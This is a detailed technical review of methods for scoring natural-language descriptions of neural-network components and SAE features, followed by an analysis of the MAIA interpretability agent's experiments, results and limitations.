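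Replacing the river with a street makes almost no difference, which counts against "money near a river". Replacing "bank" with "lender" removes nearly all the activation even though the sentence still mentions money and a river, so neither "finance" nor "money near a river" fits well. The canoe sentence has nothing to do with finance, yet its activation is still 6.9. "The word *bank*" is the best of the three descriptions, but the drop from 8.6 to 6.9 suggests that the feature responds somewhat more strongly when the text is about money.

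If the canoe sentence had given 0.4, none of the three descriptions would have been right. The feature would have needed both the word and the financial context, and "*bank* in the sense of a financial institution" would have been a better description.

All the edits either replace "bank" or come before it, since words added after it could not change the activation there.

The researcher should repeat the four versions with other sentences, since "lender" or "canoe" might have an effect of its own. "Credit union" or "building society" could replace "lender", and "fishing rod" could replace "canoe". The researcher could then use a short template to quickly test "Bank", "banks" and the Spanish "banco", to see whether the feature responds to one token or to the word in all its forms.

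## Scoring a description against the component

A description of a component implies predictions about inputs that its author never saw, and researchers score it by checking some of those predictions. Their choice of predictions matters because a description can be wrong in more than one way.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose that this feature is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and that another 30 passages contain "stop" in other contexts. Three possible descriptions would do as follows:

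| Description | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Precision, *P*, is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the feature. Recall, *R*, is the share of activating passages that fit the description. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

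A common check is to show people a component's exemplars and ask whether the description fits, as Bau and colleagues did for Network Dissection. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this measures only recall. The description "stop" would pass perfectly, even on exemplars its author had never seen, because every passage that activates the component contains the word.

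Recall also depends on what counts as active. For the invented component that responds to cat faces and car fronts, the description "cat faces" has a recall of 1 if only activations above 9 count, 0.88 if the threshold is 6, and 0.37 if it is 3.

### Predicting the activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and scored the descriptions by simulation. A language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts the neuron's activation at every token. If *a*ᵢ is the real activation at token *i* and *c*ᵢ the predicted one, the score is their correlation,

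*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)²),

where *ā* and *c̄* are the averages.

In the passage "Stop! Please don't stop", with punctuation ignored and each word treated as one token, the activations of the "stop" feature might be 0, 0, 0 and 8. The correct description leads to predictions such as 0, 0, 0 and 10, which give a correlation of 1 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The description "stop" leads to predictions of 10, 0, 0 and 10, which lower the correlation to 0.58.

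Simulation can therefore expose a description that is too broad, but only if the passages include counterexamples. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. In the invented corpus, five random passages have an 86% chance of containing no "stop" in the wrong context, so the description "stop" would usually score as well as the correct one.

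Most neurons scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. Bills and colleagues reached an average of 0.718 in that layer by searching for directions instead. They had a model describe a direction, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the predictions made from the description, and repeated both steps. This finds directions that are easy to describe, but the network may make no particular use of them.

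Even a high score is only a correlation on one kind of text. OpenAI warned in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, its announcement of the work, that high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on text unlike that used in the test.

Detection is an alternative to simulation in which the scoring model is given the description and several whole passages, and predicts which passages activate the component. One prediction per passage takes far less computation than one per token, which matters for projects such as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. However, detection doesn't test whether the description explains where in the passage the activation occurs or how strong it is. If a feature responds to the word "bank" and the corpus mostly uses that word for financial institutions, the inaccurate description "finance" will still pick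 out most of the right passages.

Detection scores also depend heavily on the mix of passages in the test. If a test contains the 10 active passages and 10 random inactive ones, the description "stop" will wrongly match only about 0.3 inactive passages on average. Its precision is about 0.97 in the test but 0.25 in the corpus.

### Making inputs from the description

A corpus may have few examples of what a description mentions, and the researcher would still have to find them. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoid this search by generating the images:

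1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, for example 50.
2. Measure the component's activation on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset that the network learned from.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

Their main score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). With *n* control activations *a* and *m* activations *b* for the described images, it is

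AUC = (number of pairs with *a* < *b*) / (*n* × *m*).

Suppose the described images produce activations of 6, 5 and 1, and the controls produce 2, 0 and 0. The 6 and the 5 are each higher than all three control activations, and the 1 is higher than two of them. The described image therefore has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If no two activations were equal, a useless description would score about 0.5.

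This formula counts ties as losses. That hardly matters when activations are rarely equal, but many SAE features are exactly 0 on most inputs. If the described and control inputs all give 0, the formula returns 0, which looks worse than chance. Counting each tie as half a win, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, gives 0.5 instead.

The AUC also does not reflect the size of the differences, so Kopf and colleagues use the mean activation difference (MAD) as well. They subtract the average control activation from the average described activation and divide by the standard deviation of the controls. In the example this is (4 − 0.67)/1.15 = 2.9. If the activation of 6 had been 60, the AUC would still be 0.89 but the MAD would be 18.5, so a single unusual image can dominate the MAD.

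To check the method, Kopf and colleagues scored the output neurons of four image classifiers, using the class names as the correct descriptions. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class.

They then compared three description methods on inner neurons of six networks. MILAN, which writes free text, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a long list of words, averaged 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which chooses from dataset labels, averaged 0.73 to 0.96, but it has an advantage because it already picks descriptions by their AUC. MILAN may have an unfair disadvantage because it often writes phrases such as "white areas" that are hard for an image generator to draw.

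*LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to find descriptions iteratively, still scores them with CoSy. LINE also generates images of candidate concepts during its search, so a quirk of the image generator could help a description both when LINE chooses it and when CoSy scores it.

Generation detects overly broad descriptions well. If a language model wrote sentences for "stop", many would not contain "don't" or "won't" and would fail to activate the feature. But it detects overly narrow descriptions poorly, as does DAFI's Input score. Sentences written for "*stop* after *don't*" would all activate the feature, and so would sentences written for the correct description, so both descriptions would get nearly the same AUC.

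### An early audit of high-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the descriptions from Bills and colleagues. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the best 0.6% of all the neurons described. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each token fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

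The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Randomly assigned descriptions had an F1 of 0, so the real ones contained information, but they were much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

These results somewhat overstate the case against simulation, for two reasons. First, Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above 0, whereas Bills and colleagues claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A description could do that and still have low recall at a threshold of 0. Second, Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between F1 and simulation score (−0.1), but all 300 neurons had simulation scores between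 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Scoring a description is difficult partly because its wording can be ambiguous. To test "years between 2000 and 2003", someone has to decide whether 2003 is included and whether "the year before 2002" counts. Huang and colleagues included both. A different reading would give different test sentences and perhaps a different score.

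They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions implied, which is a separate question from whether the descriptions predict the activations. For a neuron described as responding to years, for example, one can give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for another year, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They found little or no such effect.

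### Features that skip some of their own examples

When a generated sentence fails to activate an SAE feature, the description may be wrong, or the feature may be inactive on text that any reader would expect to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities by generating text from activating examples instead of a description. They collect 15 examples for a feature, each cut to the active token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

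This requires features that still activate on short texts. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that were inactive on more than 10% of their shortened examples. Only 2,061 of 10,000 features from a very wide SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B remained. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long contexts.

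Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call this many, though 82 is only 6% of the 1,347. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that is active on 70% of suitable texts would have a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Chance is much less likely to explain the 23 scores of 0.2 or less.

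To check that the language model's texts were suitable, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. So the failures seem to come mostly from the features rather than from unsuitable texts.

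One known cause is absorption. Training rewards an SAE for keeping few features active, so a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra if another feature already represents algebra. Someone describing the mathematics feature from its exemplars would write "mathematics" and have no reason to add "except algebra". Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

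### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas with two sanity checks. They started with correct labels for whether each input contained the concept that a component responds to. In the first check, they randomly deleted half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases.

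They also ranked correct and incorrect descriptions of components whose function they knew, such as the final layer of a classifier. The last column of the table shows how well each formula separated the correct descriptions from the incorrect ones, from about 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The other columns show how often the score fell noticeably on real components.

| Formula | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Separates known answers |
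|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half top inputs and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |

The two correlation rows use the same formula, so the difference between them comes only from the sampling. Oversampling the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall, which explains how descriptions with high simulation scores could do badly in the audit by Huang and colleagues. Precision separated the known answers from the wrong ones fairly well despite failing the first check, probably because few of the wrong answers were narrower versions of the right one.

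Most failures occur because components are active on only a small share of inputs. Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a clear example. In the invented corpus, the description "stop" gives 30 wrong predictions in 1,000 passages, an accuracy of 97%, while "never active" gives only 10, an accuracy of 99%. This component is active on 1% of passages, and SAE features are often active on a much smaller share.

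Scoring with generated inputs is limited because the control photographs are unlabelled. Some may show the thing described, and a formula that penalised this would penalise correct descriptions. Formulas without this penalty also fail to penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combining the two, as Huang and colleagues did.

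Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for instance, passes both, but its score changes a lot if the same constant is added to every activation. None of these formulas can correct mistakes made by the person or model that labels the inputs.

### Components with known answers

Output neurons are convenient for testing description methods because each has a class name, but the name may not be a complete description. ResNet18's "Siberian husky" output also responds strongly to dog sleds and snow. A method that reported this would be more accurate than one that answered only "husky", but it could score lower when graded against the class name.

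Researchers avoid this problem with synthetic components built to follow a known rule. For example, a component might output an object detector's confidence for "dog" when the detector also finds a leash, and 0 otherwise. The correct description is then "a dog with a leash", and a description that mentions only dogs is incomplete. The detector's mistakes still affect the component's output.

In 2023 Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and their co-authors published FIND, a benchmark of functions that resemble parts of trained networks and come with correct descriptions. Some functions work on numbers and others on text, and many have complications such as noise or a rule that changes over part of the range. The task is to describe a function from its outputs alone. An agent built on a language model often worked out a function's overall structure but tended to miss local details. For example,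 if a function doubled every number except those between 10 and 12, the agent might report only the doubling.

Known answers also make mistakes easier to classify. If a description of the dog-and-leash component omits the leash, one can check whether the agent's experiments included a dog without one. With a trained component, nobody could be sure that the leash mattered. For this reason, part of the evaluation of MAIA, an agent covered in the next section, uses synthetic vision neurons.

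Synthetic components, however, are simpler than trained ones. Each follows a rule that somebody could write down, whereas a trained unit may respond to several unrelated things, fail to respond to some examples of what it usually detects, or have no short description. A method that fails on synthetic components is unlikely to do well on trained ones, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work on them. Some researchers therefore also test whether an agent can reproduce published findings about trained models.

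### Training a model with the score

*SAEExplainer* uses a generation score to train the model that writes the descriptions. This model receives the direction of an SAE feature, inserted among its own activations, and has to put its meaning into words. It first learns from existing Neuronpedia descriptions. After that, it improves through comparisons:

1. It writes six candidate descriptions of a feature.
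2. Another language model writes four short texts for each candidate.
3. The highest activation that any of the four texts produces is the candidate's score.
4. The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the best of those that score at least 15% lower.
5. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of answers, makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

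If the six candidates scored 30, 27, 24, 10, 3 and 0, the one with 30 would be preferred and the one with 24 rejected. The one with 27 is too close to the top score, at only 10% lower. Rejecting the candidate with 24 instead of the one with 0 gives the model a harder comparison, because both descriptions sound plausible and partly work. The procedure runs twice, and the improved model writes the candidates for the second round.

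The main test used features that SAEExplainer had not seen in training, from two layers of each of three language models. A language model wrote ten sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. SAEExplainer's success rates ranged from 27% to 58%. It beat the best alternative in all six layers, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. The alternatives included descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The default Neuronpedia descriptions, which SAEExplainer had first learned from, reached 16% to 38%.

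This test closely resembles the training signal, although the researchers used separate prompts for each. The human test with near misses is more independent of that signal. Annotators using SAEExplainer's descriptions picked the activating text for 43.7 of 50 features on average, compared with 40.7 using Claude's and 31.0 using Neuronpedia's. The advantage over Claude is encouraging but uncertain, because the test had three annotators and 50 features.

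Like other generation scores, the training signal doesn't penalise a description for leaving out other inputs that activate the feature. For one feature, the model's description changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to one about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The new description is better at producing activating text, but the score doesn't measure whether other navies' ships activate the feature just as strongly.

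The signal also does not reliably penalise descriptions that are too broad, because only the best of the four texts counts. If a quarter of the sentences written for "stop" activated the feature from the start of this section, at least one in a set of four would activate it 68% of the time. An average over all four would penalise the failures.

The researchers observed a related trade-off when they increased the number of candidates from 2 to 10. The descriptions became more useful for generating text that activates the feature, but less useful for recognising what the model writes when someone amplifies it. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows the description's meaning.

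## MAIA, an agent that writes its own experiments

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, runs experiments on every component it describes, unlike SAEExplainer, which uses test results only during training. MAIA looks at exemplars, forms hypotheses, generates or edits images to test them, and uses the resulting activations to choose its next experiment.

Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first multimodal agent (one that handles images and text) with tools for interpreting neural networks. The agent that some of them had tested on FIND a year earlier worked only with text. MAIA is an existing vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, with a long prompt and a library of Python functions. A user might ask it what unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP responds to, or in which settings a classifier fails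 to recognise Labradors.

### The component and the tools

The library's `System` class makes the component callable. MAIA specifies a model, a layer and a unit, and gets an object whose `neuron` function takes a list of images. For each image, the function returns the unit's highest activation and a copy of the image darkened everywhere except the region that activated the unit most. The activation is *f*(*x*) from the start of the report, pooled by taking the maximum. A classifier's output or a synthetic component can replace the unit without any other change.

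The `Tools` class contains the functions for making and examining inputs:

- `dataset_exemplars` returns the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most, with their activations and with the active regions highlighted.
- `text2image` generates an image for each written prompt, using Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- `edit_images` changes an image according to an instruction, using InstructPix2Pix.
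- `describe_images` sends images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes the highlighted region of each one.
- `summarize_images` works in the same way, but describes what a group of images has in common.
- `log_experiment` saves the results that MAIA wants to keep. Later experiments cannot use anything it leaves out.

The new instances are meant to limit confirmation bias. After several rounds of testing "dogs", MAIA might label an ambiguous patch of brown as a dog, while an instance that hasn't been given the hypothesis is less likely to. But both are GPT-4V, so the new instance will probably repeat any mistake the model makes regularly. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used these functions when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated.

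In the library printed in the paper's appendix, MAIA's editing function generates an image from a written prompt and then edits that image. MAIA therefore cannot remove one thing from a real exemplar, which would be the most direct way to test a hypothesis based on that exemplar.

MAIA also has no tool for feature visualisation, so its ideas come from the exemplars and from whatever GPT-4V suggests. This matters for CLIP because MAIA looks for exemplars in ImageNet. As the *Star Wars* unit showed, those exemplars can be very misleading when ImageNet doesn't contain what a unit responds to.

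### The loop

In pseudocode, a run looks roughly like this:

```
conversation = [library documentation, task]
repeat:
    reply = vision_language_model(conversation)
    if reply contains a final description:
        return the description
    results = run(reply.code, system, tools)
    conversation.append(reply, results)
```

After the first results, each reply contains an updated list of hypotheses and one Python function that tests them. A separate program runs the function and returns the images and activations to MAIA. For the invented unit that needs both a dog and a leash, MAIA could write this:

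```
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a dog on a leash in a park"] * 3
    edits = ["replace the leash with a scarf",
             "replace the dog with a cat",
             "change the park to a kitchen"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, "")
```

The function produces three pairs of images, each with one intended difference. If the activation drops in the scarf and cat pairs but not in the kitchen pair, "dog on a leash" becomes more likely than "dog" or "dog in a park".

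Because MAIA writes code, it isn't limited to a fixed sequence of tests. For example, it can run the same edit on ten prompts in a loop, or generate images and then have a new instance describe them.

The prompt instructs MAIA to consider both general and specific hypotheses, to list every concept if the unit responds to several, and to finish only when several experiments have confirmed its answer. But it also instructs MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the activations are higher than in previous experiments. Taken literally, this is bad advice. If MAIA's hypothesis is "dogs" and a dog without a leash gives an activation of 1.0 instead of 8.0, the low activation should make MAIA reconsider. MAIA evidently did not always follow the rule, since it dropped hypotheses that failed, but the rule may have encouraged it to look for higher activations instead of tests that could prove it wrong.

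### The bow-tie neuron

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. These photographs didn't establish which feature the neuron responds to, because chins, collars, neckties and composed expressions tend to occur together in formal portraits. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as hypotheses.

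MAIA then tested the hypotheses with synthetic images. Showing the same object in different contexts can help separate them, and Rott Shaham and colleagues give the examples of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. If the neuron activated strongly for the pet, it would need neither a human chin nor a human expression. A high activation for the child would show that the neuron doesn't respond only to adults, but it could still be responding to formal clothes, because the generator may well draw a smart shirt under the bow tie.

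MAIA made a more controlled comparison by adding a bow tie to an image of a human face, and the activation rose. The chin and the expression were already in the image, so they cannot explain the rise on their own unless the edit changed them. Formal clothes are also a less likely explanation, unless the edit added a collar and jacket too.

"Bow ties" is therefore the simplest description that fits, but other descriptions remain possible. The neuron might need both a face and a bow tie, as the dog-and-leash unit needs both of its properties. A picture of a bow tie on a table would test this. The neuron might also respond to anything worn around the neck, which MAIA could test by adding a scarf or an ordinary necktie to the same face. Finally, MAIA compared only one face with and without a bow tie, and the rise might not occur with other faces.

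### How well the descriptions predict activations

To test whether MAIA's descriptions were accurate in general, Rott Shaham and colleagues randomly chose 100 units from various layers of each of three networks: ResNet-152, a convolutional classifier; DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels; and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder.

They compared MAIA mainly with MILAN, a captioning model that some of them had introduced in 2022. MILAN was trained on descriptions that people had written for units in other networks. It describes a new unit from its exemplars in one step, without testing the description. For a quarter of the units, the team also had descriptions from eight interpretability researchers, who received MAIA's instructions and tools, wrote their own programs, and used the same format for their descriptions. The researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments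 per unit, but as many as 39 for difficult ones.

The test resembles CoSy, in that it generates images from the descriptions:

1. GPT-4 reads each description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images. For the description "intricate masks", a positive prompt might be a Venetian mask and a neutral one a red bus.
2. With descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and an expert, this gives a common pool of 42 prompts for the unit.
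3. Another instance of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit each description best and the seven that fit it least.
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the researchers average the unit's activations on them.

A good description should give a high average for the positive images and a low one for the neutral images. The paper's appendix also includes results for CLIP-Dissect, the method that chooses a description from a long list of words. The table shows how far the average for positive images was above the average for neutral ones:

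| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

(For DINO, the published averages for the experts and for MAIA's neutral images do not match the published results for the separate layers. For these, the table uses averages recalculated from the layers, weighted by the number of units in each.)

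MAIA clearly did better than MILAN on all three networks, but CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, did slightly better than MAIA on both ResNet-152 and CLIP. These results are averages that give too much weight to units with a wide range of activations, so the team also divided each unit's activations by their 95th percentile. MAIA then scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect, by 0.85 to 0.80 on ResNet-152 and 1.14 to 1.12 on CLIP.

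MAIA was far better than CLIP-Dissect on DINO, but most of its success there came from one layer. In the ninth MLP layer, which supplied 25 of the 100 units, MAIA's positive images averaged 6.31 and its neutral ones −0.81. This layer accounts for more than four fifths of the overall difference.

In some early layers, the descriptions had almost no predictive value. In the first group of residual blocks in ResNet-152, MAIA's positive and neutral images produced average activations of 0.78 and 0.69. In the corresponding part of CLIP, the averages were 2.10 and 2.07. The experts did even worse there, with lower averages for positive images than for neutral ones, although they described only a few of these units. Early units often respond to simple patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle, which may be hard to describe or generate.

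The test is also rather easy to pass. A red bus is a poor control for "masks", and bare faces or helmets would be more informative. The common pool also helps vague descriptions, because a description such as "faces" can be matched with the masks that another method suggested. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure mainly serves to compare methods and works only if at least some of the descriptions lead to relevant prompts.

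A smaller experiment used real photographs. Participants read a description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet images strongly activated the unit. The other three sets were random, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Ten people judged each of about 25 units per network:

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
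| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA again beat MILAN every time, but the experts' descriptions were more useful than MAIA's on every network, and much more useful on DINO. This test is arguably better than the first, because its results don't also depend on an image generator or language model. They suggest that the paper's abstract overstates MAIA's performance a little when it calls MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of experts.

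### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons so that they could compare descriptions with known answers. An object detector called Grounding DINO searches the image for a concept, and its confidence becomes the neuron's activation. A second model, SAM, outlines the area to highlight. The concepts come from a collection of 60,000 human descriptions of units in trained networks.

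Some of the neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes or tails. Others imitate polysemantic units and respond to either of two concepts, such as "fire or fur". The rest are conditional, like the dog-and-leash component in the previous section.

When both concepts of a two-concept neuron are present, its activation is the average of the two confidences, which makes the neuron harder to interpret. Suppose the detector for the neuron "dog or car" is 0.8 confident about a dog and 0.4 confident about a car. The dog alone gives 0.8, but the dog beside the car gives 0.6. An agent that tests cars only by adding them to pictures of dogs would see the activation fall and might conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to cars. To avoid this mistake, it would have to test a car by itself.

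Ten crowd workers judged each comparison by choosing which of two descriptions better matched the correct answer. For the neuron "tail", one description might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and the other "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials, MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%.

The preference for MAIA over the experts is too small to mean much. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, giving about 210 judgements. Even if these were independent, chance could move the result by about 0.07 in either direction. The paper gives a margin of error of only 0.001, which looks far too narrow for 210 judgements. MAIA and the experts were therefore about equally good on these neurons, and both were clearly better than MILAN.

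A preference also does not show that the winning description was right. If both descriptions of the dog-and-leash neuron left out the leash, the judges would still have had to choose one.

Synthetic neurons are limited to what the detector can find, which excludes edges and abstract patterns such as the spokes shared by bicycle wheels and some flowers. MAIA and the experts therefore nearly tied on a test that left out the low-level patterns that may explain why both did poorly in early layers of the trained networks.

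### Removing and replacing tools

To see which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the first test on the quarter of the trained units that the experts had described. MAIA did worse on average if it had only exemplars or only generated images, although it did not fail completely in either case. They also replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3, a better image generator from OpenAI. The table shows by how much positive images exceeded neutral ones:

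| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

(The paper labels the middle column only "SD-v1.5", which could mean the complete system or generated images alone.)

Restricting MAIA to exemplars hurt its performance only a little on ResNet-152 but a lot on CLIP, possibly because the exemplars came from ImageNet, which ResNet-152 was trained on and CLIP was not. Generated images could then have made up for exemplars that matched CLIP's units poorly. This is only a guess, given that there were only about 25 units per network.

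DALL-E 3 helped considerably on two networks and not at all on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that MAIA's tools limit it more than its ability to use them does. This seems only partly right, because the experts had the same tools and their descriptions helped people more in the test with real photographs, so MAIA could have used its tools better. And if the test images also came from DALL-E 3, some of the gain could reflect better test images instead of better descriptions.

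### Finding units that ignore the background

The most convincing evidence for MAIA comes from using it to repair a classifier, because success is measured by the classifier's accuracy rather than by people's opinions of a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues used Spawrious, a dataset of artificial images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. The test images pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that has learned to recognise snow instead of the dog will make mistakes.

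They trained ResNet-18, a small network with 512 units in its last hidden layer, on about 22,800 of these images. They used ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, to pick the 50 most informative units. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and classified it as "selective" if it responded to a single breed regardless of setting, or "spurious" if it responded to several breeds or depended on the background. MAIA often generated images of all four breeds in different environments, and if a unit's exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the unit was responding to the background. They prompted MAIA to choose "spurious" when in doubt.

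MAIA kept 22 units. The team fitted a new final classifier to those units, using the original unbalanced data, and compared its accuracy with several alternatives:

| Units used | Number of units | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the original model | 512 | no | 0.731 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 | 50 | no | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | no | 0.705 ± 0.05 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 | 22 | no | 0.757 |
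| Chosen from the 50 by MILAN's descriptions | 23 | no | 0.786 |
| Chosen from the 50 by GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | no | 0.690 |
| Chosen from the 50 by MAIA | 22 | no | 0.837 |
| Chosen by ℓ1, tuned for accuracy | 147 | yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by ℓ1 | 22 | yes | 0.865 |

A random choice of 22 units and ℓ1's choice of 22 both did worse than the full 50, so reducing the number of units does not explain MAIA's result. Of the 10.6 percentage point improvement over the original model, ℓ1 contributed 4.8 before MAIA started, and MAIA's selection added 5.8.

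MAIA even reached about the same accuracy as one of the methods that used balanced data, in which every breed appears equally often with every background. This is useful because balanced data may not exist for a real problem. If it does, the simpler ℓ1 method with 22 units is more accurate and needs no agent. The balanced sets had only 320 images each.

The GPT-4V row gives the result of using the same model as MAIA without experiments. GPT-4V described each unit's exemplars, and the researchers kept the units whose descriptions mentioned dogs but not their backgrounds. The result was no better than choosing units at random, which suggests that MAIA did better because of its experiments.

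However, MAIA also had better instructions. The prompt defined "selective" and "spurious", listed the breeds and the environments, and explained that a unit might respond to a breed only in certain contexts. It left out which breed went with which background, but it made backgrounds an obvious thing to test. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier might not know whether to worry about the background, the lighting or a watermark. The images also suited MAIA's tools unusually well, because Spawrious was generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MAIA generates its images with version 1.5. MAIA's test images therefore probably looked much like the classifier's training data.

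### Searching a classifier for biases

In another application, Rott Shaham and colleagues asked MAIA to look for biases in ResNet-152's output classes. Given the name of a class, MAIA had to find settings in which the class was present but its score was relatively low, or a subset of the class that received higher scores. The prompt suggested possible biases, such as gender, ethnicity, context and breed. MAIA used the same tools as before, on a different component and task.

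MAIA did not find a bias in every class. For "flagpole", it reported that the classifier behaved uniformly. This is mildly reassuring, because MAIA was prompted to reveal biases and could have invented one. But the image generator is known to struggle with "a flagpole without a flag". If MAIA asked for bare flagpoles and the generator added flags, MAIA would have missed any reliance on the flag.

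A low score can mislead in the opposite way. If the generator draws an object badly in an unusual setting, the classifier's low score may be justified. Rott Shaham and colleagues call the search a preliminary demonstration and acknowledge that it found only broad categories of failure. They also warn that a lack of evidence from MAIA is not evidence that a model has no bias.

### Mistakes by the agent and its tools

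Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA sometimes drew its conclusion from a single image. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than any exemplar had. It then stopped and wrote a description specific to that scene without checking whether a broader one would fit, which is confirmation bias. MAIA could have tested the description with a few more underwater scenes and a few similar scenes on land. The prompt may have contributed to the mistake, because it rewarded higher activations and asked for very specific descriptions.

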